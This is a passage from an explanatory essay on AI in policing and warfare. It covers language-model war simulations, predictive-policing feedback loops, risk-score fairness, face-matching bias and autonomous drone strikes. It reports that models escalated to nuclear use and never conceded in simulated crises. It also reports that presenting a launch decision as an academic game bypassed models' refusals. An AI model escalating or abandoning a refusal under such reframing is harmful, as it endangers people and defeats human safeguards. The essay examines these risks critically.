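If the explanation is right, an armed police robot could provoke some of the violence it then has to handle. The robot would not panic, but a suspect might, and if the suspect attacked a bystander, the robot could have a lawful reason to use force. This is an inference, because the trial involved no robots. It still strengthens the case for sending an unarmed robot first, which would remove the officer's fear without showing the suspect a weapon.

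### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have recently used large language models as unemotional decision-makers in simulated wars. These models, the kind of software behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of human writing.

Rivera and colleagues tested five models in an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries without human oversight. Over a crisis lasting 14 simulated days, each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, according to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025).

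In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic strike, an attack on the enemy's homeland, in 76%. The table shows how often each model did these things in the games it played.

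| Model | Used tactical weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times through a simulated accident rather than by choice. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one, and this turned two of GPT-5.2's severe attacks or threats into full nuclear exchanges. But no model ever chose any of the eight available moves that involved giving something up, from a minor concession to surrender, even when it was losing.

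Payne suggests that the models may lack a fear that restrains people. Intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and a model can discuss nuclear war without feeling any. If he is right, an emotion that Arkin wants to remove from the checkpoint may have helped prevent a nuclear war. Payne's other explanation is that human restraint may be more fragile than it appears, since nuclear powers have faced few such crises.

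Other results make it hard to say what the models' tendencies are. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variants and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though they threatened to use them in 8 to 22% of answers. Payne's figure of 95% is higher partly because his games contained about 31 moves each, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of games would include at least one. Deadlines also explain some of the difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in Payne's games without a deadline, but in every game with one.

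Even the language of a question can change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) presents nine models with the same imaginary conflict and changes only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several had refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch, so the experiment presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Describing the same act differently was enough to remove the refusal, which is a warning for anyone who hopes to build refusal into a machine.

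Few of these experiments include people for comparison. One exception, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), compares language models with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. It finds broad agreement overall but significant differences in particular actions. Without such a comparison, a high rate of escalation may be due more to the game's design than to the model. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial", with invented states and conditions for winning, and human players might also fire missiles in such a game to avoid losing.

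The simulations are weaker still as evidence about weapons. The software that guides a drone to a truck compares images and does not process deadlines or reputation, so we cannot infer from a language model's conduct in a nuclear game whether the drone would spare a man with his hands up. Language models are also not a clean test of what happens without emotion. They were trained on human writing, and in Payne's games their justifications for escalation cited the need to avoid looking weak, a reason that a proud or frightened leader might give.

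The results are more directly relevant to decision-support systems, because officials may use language models to draft the options they choose from. Jensen and colleagues asked each model each question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced different advice.

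## Does software free force from prejudice?

Parole formulas and programs that compare faces can be biased even though they feel no hostility towards anyone. Software can acquire bias from unequal records, from its designers' choices and from the way people use it. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) trace bias in military software to much the same sources.

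Software that predicts crime usually learns from police records, which show where officers looked as well as where people broke the law. If people on two streets use cannabis at the same rate but officers search pedestrians on only one of them, the records will show a drug problem only on that street. Even accurate data can mislead. If an army watched some districts much more closely than others, a correct list of the militant cells it has attacked will make those districts look unusually dangerous.

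Designers then have to decide what the program should predict. No police force has a list of everyone who has committed a crime, so designers use a *proxy*, a measurable substitute, such as past arrests in place of crimes committed. Someone also has to label the examples, perhaps deciding whether a photograph of a man with a rifle shows a fighter or a hunter. Deleting race from the data does not prevent bias, because a postcode or an age at first arrest can carry much of the same information.

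Even a perfect program can add to unequal treatment if officers use it mostly on one group. In South Wales, police can photograph someone with a smartphone and check the face against custody photographs. Ethnic minorities make up about 7% of the area's population and 11% of the people police arrest. They made up 24% of the people officers chose to check in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). Officers checked only 271 people that year, but the gap is too wide to be chance. Officers picked these people themselves before using the software.

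### From patrols to arrests and back

Unequal records do more damage when a program's predictions affect what is recorded next. PredPol, a program that Los Angeles and other American cities used, treated each crime as temporarily raising the chance of others nearby, much as an earthquake does. It used counts of past incidents but no information about residents' race. Each day police sent officers to the places where it predicted the most crime.

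Suppose one neighbourhood starts with a high count of recorded crimes because police have always patrolled it heavily, and the program recommends sending more officers there. The officers see and arrest drug dealers whom nobody would have noticed in a district without patrols. These arrests raise the count, so the program recommends the same neighbourhood again, even if nobody involved has anything against the people who live there.

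*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to prove how extreme this can become. One officer covers two areas, and the crime record is an urn of balls, red for one area and black for the other. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If he finds a crime, he adds another ball of the same colour.

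Even if both areas have exactly the same crime rate, the patrols don't even out. The long-run split depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on luck in the early days. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, a final split near 90:10 is as likely as one near 50:50. The officer cannot discover that the crime rates are equal, because he gets no data from the area he isn't visiting.

Suppose a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% of the time in the other. If patrols were proportional to crime, the officer would go to the second area on about 52% of days. In the model, he ends up going there almost every day.

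These results are worrying because they arise even when the officer in the model has no prejudice and finds crime exactly as often as it occurs. Real officers may search some people more readily than others, which would skew the records further.

Residents also report crimes, and their reports arrive whether or not an officer is nearby, so they weaken the loop. Let *a* and *b* be the crime rates in the two areas, and let *w* be the weight in the records of crimes that officers discover for themselves, with the remaining weight on reports. In the long run, the share of patrols that goes to the first area, *x*, satisfies

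*x* = *a*(*wx* + 1 − *w*) / [*a*(*wx* + 1 − *w*) + *b*(*w*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *w*)].

If the crime rates are 10% and 30%, the quieter area has a quarter of the crime and should get a quarter of the patrols. The formula gives these results:

| Weight on crimes that officers discover | Patrols in the quieter area |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Half | 18% |
| Nine-tenths | 5% |
| All | 0% |

The feedback loop should therefore be much stronger for drug offences, which the police mostly discover themselves, than for burglary, which victims usually report. Reports are biased too, since people who distrust the police may not call them. Ensign and colleagues also describe a fix that changes only the data the prediction software receives. It filters out a larger share of the crimes officers find in areas where the software was more likely to send them.

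In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on recorded drug crimes in Oakland, California, and compared the results with an estimate of drug use from a national health survey. Drug use appeared fairly even across the city, but the algorithm repeatedly flagged the neighbourhoods where police had already made most of their drug arrests. Police following its predictions would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

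A field trial in Los Angeles, reported by P. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler in 2018, had a more reassuring result. Police patrolled places chosen by an algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others, and the ethnic mix of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had an interest in the result because they had helped to found PredPol. But the finding is not surprising, since the trial concerned burglary and car crime, where the feedback loop should be weak. The trial also compared the software only with the analysts, so it suggests that the software made arrests no less fair than before, but both methods could still be unfair.

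### The arithmetic of fairness

Even without a feedback loop, a risk score can satisfy one reasonable idea of fairness and violate another. Take a score that marks some prisoners as likely to offend again. Its *precision* is the share of the marked prisoners who do reoffend, and its *detection rate* is the share of all reoffenders whom it marks. Its *false positive rate* is the share of people who would not reoffend but whom it marks anyway. If *p* is the base rate, meaning the share of a group who reoffend, then

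false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate.

Suppose the score has 70% precision and a 70% detection rate for each of two groups of 1,000 prisoners. According to the records, half of one group and a fifth of the other reoffend.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the score marks | 350 | 140 |
| Others the score marks | 150 | 60 |
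| People who would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

With these base rates, the score cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates across the two groups. A parole board could rightly call it fair because a marked prisoner has a 70% chance of reoffending in either group. A prisoner who would never have reoffended, from the group with the higher base rate, would also be right to object that such people were four times as likely to be marked in his group as in the other.

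The designers could make the false positive rates equal, but only by giving up something else. They could mark 240 harmless people in the group with the lower base rate instead of 60. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 30%, but 180 more harmless people would be marked, and precision in that group would fall to 37%. Or they could mark fewer people in the group with the higher base rate. To keep the same precision, the detection rate in that group would have to fall from 70% to 17.5%, so the score would miss most of the reoffenders. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score marks no harmless people.

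This arithmetic came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score that many American courts used. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those not charged with a new crime within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of Black people and 59% of white people reoffended.

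The two sides were measuring different things. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting these rates into the formula, with each group's precision and detection rate, gives false positive rates of about 45% and 24%, close to what ProPublica found. Alexandra Chouldechova published the formula in a 2017 paper about COMPAS, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result around the same time. Their proofs show that no score could have met both standards with those recorded rates, so somebody had to choose between them, but they do not show that COMPAS was fair.

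Recorded rates may themselves be skewed. If half of each group reoffends, but the police catch every reoffender in one group and only two in five in the other, the records will show the example's rates of 50% and 20%. In the second group, 300 of the 800 people with no recorded reoffence would in fact have reoffended. Neither the formula nor a test of the score against the same records can reveal this. That would take separate evidence of what people did, such as the health survey that Lum and Isaac used.

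### What tests of face matching have found

Researchers can measure bias more directly in face matching, because they can use photographs of people whose identities they know. The most useful recent figures are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the program British police use to search custody photographs on the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and White women and men.

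The program gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and can hide candidates that score below a set threshold. To count false positives, the laboratory searched the database using photographs of volunteers who were not in it, so every candidate above the threshold was a mistake. The table shows how often a search produced at least one false positive.

| Volunteer's group | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
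|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the overall rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers and 0.04% for White volunteers, but almost all of that gap came from searches for women. Results reported separately by race and by sex would not have shown this. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

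Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false positive, but the program then found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database, down from 99.0%. It found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of White volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. This inequality is much less harmful to innocent people than unequal false positives, because it means that police fail to identify some people they are looking for.

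A false positive harms someone whose photograph is already in the database. That person is usually from the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph, so the spread of errors across groups depends heavily on whose photographs the police submit. The laboratory estimated this spread at a threshold of 0.7 if searches matched the make-up of arrests in England and Wales. Black women would account for 9% of the wrong top candidates, down from 37% when the searches covered all groups equally, and White men would account for 29%. But in the arrest figures the laboratory used, Black women were only about 1% of the people arrested and White men about 69%, so the program would still put a large extra burden on Black women. The real burden may differ because the police database, unlike the test database, does not hold equal numbers from each group.

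The photographs in the test were mostly sharp and well posed, while police often have only a blurred image from a security camera. The test also measured the program alone, before any officer had looked at the candidates, so it does not show how many innocent people the police questioned or arrested.

Live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, has produced few false alerts in London. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. Ten mistakes are too few to compare ethnic groups reliably. Alerts can also be accurate even if the police chose the watchlist or the locations unfairly.

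Differences in accuracy between groups are avoidable in face matching. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported on 189 algorithms. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for some groups as for others, but several from Chinese companies did well on East Asian faces, probably because their developers had trained them on more of those faces. The best programs have since become much more accurate. Policing Insight reports that the 16 leading algorithms in NIST's tests miss fewer than 1% of the people they should recognise, at a false positive rate of 0.3%, and that people make far more mistakes at the same kind of task.

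People also make biased errors when matching faces, and psychologists have repeatedly found that witnesses are worse at recognising faces from other ethnic groups than from their own. A police force that gave up face-matching software would depend more on witnesses and on officers who look through photographs, and their error rates might differ even more between ethnic groups. To find out, researchers would have to give officers and software the same photographs, including poor-quality ones, and count the errors for each group.

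### Young men as presumed fighters

In war, age and sex can become proxies for being a combatant, even without artificial intelligence. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a drone strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent. Such a rule makes a strike look more accurate than it was, because a farmer who dies near a militant is recorded as another militant.

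If an army trained targeting software on these records, the program would learn that young men near known militants are usually fighters. If the army then tested the software on more records of the same kind, the results would look excellent, because classifying the farmer as a fighter would count as a correct answer.

SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published in 2025, describes how software could repeat such mistakes. If its training data present groups of armed young men as the enemy, it may mistake men who are hunting or firing into the air at a celebration for fighters. An analyst might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of a fighter avoiding surveillance, but the SIPRI researchers Bruun and Bo point out that migrant workers may use them too. The risk is greatest when the enemy wears no uniform, because the target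 profile must then depend on behaviour.

Surrender can also look different in different places. SIPRI asked a group of experts to consider an imaginary flying weapon that held its fire when it detected arms raised above the head. Several objected that people in some cultures surrender with other gestures. Soldiers also surrender fairly rarely, so a program may have few examples to learn from.

Bias can endanger civilians even when the software does not mistake them for fighters. A program that estimates how many civilians are near a target may overlook people in wheelchairs if its training images include none. If it bases the estimate on phone activity, it will undercount people in poor villages where few have phones. A commander who relied on the estimate could then approve a strike she would have rejected as disproportionate had she known who was there. War can also make good data out of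 date. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict.

A careless failure to check a program for such errors could violate the duty to take precautions, even if nobody meant any harm. The separate ban on "adverse distinction", meaning discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or sex, certainly protects prisoners and others in an army's power, but governments and lawyers have not agreed that it also protects people the army is targeting.

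Better data would help, but to collect it an army would have to watch the local population more closely. Bruun and Bo therefore also favour limiting what autonomous weapons attack. The danger of bias is low if the weapon attacks clearly identifiable military objects in places without civilians, because the software then doesn't have to interpret human behaviour.

These examples are all plausible, but very few people have measured how often such errors happen. SIPRI's 2025 report draws on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. Blanchard and Bruun called the humanitarian effects of bias in military AI "relatively underexplored". No army appears to have published a test of its targeting software that compares errors by age, sex or ethnicity, as the National Physical Laboratory did for face matching. It is therefore impossible to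 say how biased this software is, or whether it is more or less biased than the soldiers and analysts who would otherwise choose the targets.

### Where a program did better than judges

The best evidence in favour of software comes from bail decisions. "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, examines about 758,000 decisions by New York City judges between 2008 and 2013 on whether to release people before trial. Under state law, the judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict this risk from facts such as the current charge, past record and age, but did not give it the defendant's race.

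The comparison was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if a judge had released him. Perhaps the judges had also noticed something in court that the records left out. The researchers got round this by comparing lenient judges with stricter ones, who heard similar cases because cases were assigned largely by chance. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, since they knew how those cases turned out. The program then chose which of these people to jail until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. It did better than the stricter judges while jailing no more people.

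In a simulation of the whole system, the program could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court. When the researchers required the program to release the same share of each racial group, failures to appear still fell by about 23%.

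These would be large gains, and many of the people who stayed out of jail would be Black or Hispanic. The gains also show why it is not enough to prove that a program is biased, because the judges, police officers and guards who would otherwise decide may be worse.

The results come from a simulation, though, and no judge had to follow the program. They also depend on choosing a suitable outcome to predict. Police behaviour affects records of court attendance less than records of rearrest, so the attendance records are probably fairer than those behind many prison scores. But a defendant may miss court because he cannot find childcare or leave work, and a program that treats every absence as a sign of danger will penalise him for being poor.

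### Repairing a program or a person

Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the bail study, argued in a 2019 essay that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He compared two of his own studies. In one, he and Marianne Bertrand sent thousands of invented job applications to employers and found that applications with typically white names received about 50% more replies than identical ones with typically Black names. The study took months, and it could not show which people in those companies were prejudiced or how to change their minds.

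The other study examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted medical costs as a proxy for need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The researchers found the cause in the data and worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as costs. This version reduced the bias by 84%.

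The argument applies well to policing. The National Physical Laboratory could run thousands of searches on the face-matching program, change one setting and run them again. No police officer could compare thousands of faces with 180,000 photographs under identical conditions, and an officer who knew about the test might behave better during it. An officer may also sincerely deny a prejudice that affects his decisions. If a program scores suspects, investigators can change a suspect's recorded age or address and see whether the score changes.

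However, investigators need access to the software, which companies and armies can refuse. COMPAS's owner kept its formula secret, so ProPublica had to infer from the scores how it treated people. A hidden flaw in software can also affect many more people than one officer's prejudice, because the same program can repeat the same kind of mistake in any force that uses it. POST reports that British police ran 252,798 retrospective face searches in 2024.

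Biased software also gets fixed only if the people responsible want to fix it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the national database's program was biased. They ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced possible matches then fell from 56% to 14%, and police forces complained that they were losing leads. The chiefs reversed the change the following month.

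The forces' complaint had some merit, because some of those lost leads would have pointed to the right person. But the chiefs accepted a known risk on behalf of people who had no chance to object. Even the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), heard about the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the chiefs did. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) urges all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from whom they put on a watchlist.

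The government had already bought a replacement made by Idemia and planned to bring it into use in 2026. The National Physical Laboratory found "no significant demographic variation in performance" in it, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. But in November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm for retrospective searches was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities (findings relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026)).

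The same month, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposed a law on these technologies and an independent body with powers to monitor police forces and enforce standards. If such a body had existed in 2024 and seen the test results, it might have been able to stop the chiefs from lowering the threshold again.

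## How objectives are written and what they leave out

When British police chiefs reversed an increase in the face-matching threshold, the program returned more correct matches and more false ones, though nothing else in it had changed. Targeting software and prison scores also contain thresholds that someone has to choose.

Whoever writes a machine's objective decides what the machine should look for (in a weapon, the target profile) and chooses proxies for whatever it cannot measure directly. They also set the threshold score at which the machine fires, raises an alert or bars a prisoner from a hearing.

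A machine has only its written instructions to follow. A soldier ordered to blow up a fuel tank would probably know, without being told, to wait if a school party was walking past it. A drone will wait only if its software contains that exception and its camera can pick out the children.

### How certain is certain enough?

The threshold follows from two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the person or object in view is a true target. Let *C* be the cost of a wrongful strike, and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning a true target that the machine leaves alone. A strike is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Holding fire has an expected cost of *pM*. Striking is the less costly choice only if

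(1 − *p*)*C* < *pM*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*).

| Cost of a wrongful strike compared with a miss | Certainty required |
|---|---|
| One-ninth as bad | 10% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 4 times as bad | 80% |
| 9 times as bad | 90% |
| 99 times as bad | 99% |

The rule can also be used to infer from a threshold how the two errors were weighted. An engineer who sets the threshold at 80% because it seems sensible has treated a wrongful strike as four times as bad as a miss, perhaps without noticing.

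Engineers can measure how often the software errs at each setting, but no experiment can supply the ratio, because choosing it means deciding how much an innocent person's death counts against the harm a missed fighter might do. A general who expects that fighter to ambush a convoy tomorrow will make *M* large, while the family next door would make *C* larger. If an army keeps the supplier's default setting, the supplier has made the decision for it.

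The rule also expresses Arkin's argument about self-preservation. A guard at a checkpoint may die if he fails to shoot a man carrying a bomb. If he values his life and the stranger's equally, he will shoot once he is more than 50% sure that the man has a bomb. If a robot stands there alone, the same mistake destroys only a machine. If its owner thinks losing it is a hundredth as bad as killing an innocent man, the robot should hold its fire until the estimated probability of a bomb reaches 99%.

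But a large enough *M* can justify a strike at almost any level of certainty. If missing a target were 99 times as bad as killing an innocent person, the formula would permit a strike at just over 1% certainty, which would not distinguish fighters from civilians in any serious sense. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, whatever the value of *M*, though it doesn't define how much doubt is enough. An army that uses the formula therefore needs a minimum certainty that no estimate of *M* can lower.

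The objective also needs a believable *p*, the probability that a match is correct. Recognition software usually attaches a confidence score to each match, but a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such matches are correct. To find out how many are, engineers have to compare scores with known outcomes in conditions like those of the mission.

### When the target is rare

Suppose an army scans a city of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fighters. Its software detects 90% of the fighters and wrongly marks 1% of everyone else as fighters.

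| | Fighters | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as fighters | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |
| Not marked | 100 | 98,010 | 98,110 |
| All | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,890 people the system marks, 900 are fighters, so a marked person has about a 48% chance of being one. Non-fighters outnumber fighters 99 to 1, so wrongly marking even a small percentage of them produces many false marks. Even someone who thought a wrongful strike no worse than failing to strike a fighter would need a probability of at least 50%, and so should not strike on the basis of the mark alone.

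The supplier could truthfully advertise that the software classifies 98.9% of people correctly, but a program that marked nobody would classify 99.0% correctly.

If fighters make up a share *s* of the population, *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then the probability that a marked person is a fighter is

*sd* / [*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*].

The next table keeps the same software and changes only the number of fighters.

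| Fighters among 100,000 people | Fighters marked | Others marked | Chance that a marked person is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

The top row can mislead anyone who reads test results. If the developers tested the software on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, almost every mark was right. An officer who remembers that result will trust the software far too much when using it across the city.

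To reach 90% certainty in the city without losing any detections, the engineers would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.1%. This may be achievable, because the Metropolitan Police's live face-recognition system must have had a very low false positive rate. Almost all of its alerts were correct, even though few of the people who walk past its cameras are on a watchlist.

An army could also require a second piece of evidence. If a separate system were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, the two together would mark 810 fighters and only about ten others. But if both systems rely on detecting a rifle on a man's back, a hunter wrongly marked by one will probably be marked by the other, and the second check will add much less than it seems to.

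### Why proportionality is not a fixed number

The threshold rule deals with doubt about what the target is, but proportionality can forbid a strike even when there is no doubt. A drone may identify a tank with certainty, but destroying it could still be unlawful if a bus full of civilians has stopped alongside.

A programmer might try to write the rule as

do not attack if *H* > *kA*,

where *H* is the expected harm to civilians, *A* the military advantage and *k* the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Software can at least attempt to estimate *H*. The advantage is harder, because it depends on the rest of the war. Destroying a bridge may matter enormously while an enemy column is an hour away, and hardly at all once the column has crossed. A drone that took off with the first value in its memory might arrive when the second was correct.

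People also disagree about *k*. In 2000, a committee advised the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. It suggested using what a "reasonable military commander" would decide as the standard. A court can use that standard to judge a decision, but it doesn't supply the value of *k* that a programmer needs.

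A simple cap on expected civilian deaths avoids these difficulties, but it permits some excessive strikes and forbids some justified ones. Suppose an army allows five expected civilian deaths per strike. The cap would let a drone kill five civilians to destroy a parked lorry, which would be grossly excessive. It would also require the drone to spare a missile launcher about to fire on a crowded railway station if the strike were expected to kill six civilians. Lowering the cap would reduce the number of deaths allowed in an excessive strike, but it would also block more justified strikes.

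Armies use numbers of this kind mainly to decide who has to approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's permission for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that year that they had asked more than 50 times and Rumsfeld had approved every request. A strike likely to kill 29 civilians did not need his permission, but it could still be unlawful.

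Unlike higher caps, a cap of zero avoids the need to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because the weapon attacks only where its user expects no such harm. This could work for warships on the open sea, but in a town it would rule out many lawful attacks, and an army under pressure might raise the cap.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) argues that the law requires a human to judge proportionality. A commander can make that judgement before launch, but it goes out of date during a long flight.

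### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone shaped like a model aeroplane flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away, and two men aged 41 and 48.

The fullest account, Kramer's (2026) New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, relies on the Ukrainian forensic team that examined the wreckage, and on military commanders and drone experts. They believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to this station, and that stored images of the terrain kept it on course. Near the station, its software was supposed to choose the exact target, "most likely propane tanks", which its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone never got that far; The Insider reports that it failed to get round a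 building near the station.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the reasons for thinking that no operator was in control. The drones carried cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. Ukrainian officials said that the minicomputer from the July attack was not encrypted, so they could see from its code which kinds of object the drone was meant to attack.

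The missing antennas prove little by themselves, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio link either. The code is much better evidence, but it comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. Times reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The Ukrainian account is probably right, but it relies on Ukraine's own analysis of the wreckage.

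Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres. Kramer writes that it is unclear why Russia chose these targets. Propane tanks at a petrol station are normally civilian objects, so if this account is right, people made the most important mistake, or committed the most important wrong, before the drone took off. A drone that worked perfectly would have blown up a gas tank where people were filling their cars, and might have killed more of them, so better recognition makes a weapon with this kind of objective more dangerous to civilians.

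The crash was a separate failure. A profile of a propane tank can help software find the tank, but it contains nothing about walls on the way or people standing nearby. The designers could have added a rule to turn away if the camera detected anyone within a certain distance, but neither Kramer nor Meduza mentions one.

Kramer writes that some experts argue future weapons should be required to have artificial intelligence, because an ordinary shell falls without any check on what is underneath. They have a point, since a drone with a camera could be programmed not to strike a crowd. But this protects people only if someone writes that rule and the army leaves it switched on. An army that chooses petrol stations as targets seems unlikely to do either.

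### "Everything that will be found there"

Ukraine may have given drones a much broader objective around mid-2024. Small Wars Journal describes a test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town on the eastern front, in which ten small drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked without further human input.

The story became public in June 2026, when the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy spoke to New Scientist. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice of that interview, describes drones "set to destroy anything in a given area". Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". People later flew piloted drones over the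 area to see what had happened and concluded that the autonomous ones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware.

Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and officially says it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* adds that his present company, Aero Center, took no part in the test, though he says he has first-hand knowledge of it. Meduza, citing former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, reports that Ukraine has since tested other drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths so far.

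If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the drones selected targets mainly by location, using presence in the area as a proxy for being an enemy. At a front line that civilians have fled, this may be a fairly good proxy. If 99 of every 100 people in the area are enemy soldiers, a drone that attacks anyone it finds will attack an enemy soldier 99% of the time, even if it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. But it would also attack villagers who had stayed behind or a Ukrainian patrol that had wandered in.

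An area full of enemy soldiers may still contain people the law protects, such as a medic, a man too badly wounded to fight, or a soldier who has just put down his rifle. Their location does not distinguish them from lawful targets. Counting the dead afterwards would not reliably reveal that protected people were killed, because from above, the body of a soldier who was trying to surrender may look the same as the body of one who was shooting.

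### Louisiana's parole score

People can also take an objective that made sense for one decision and use it for another. Louisiana did this with a score called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry).

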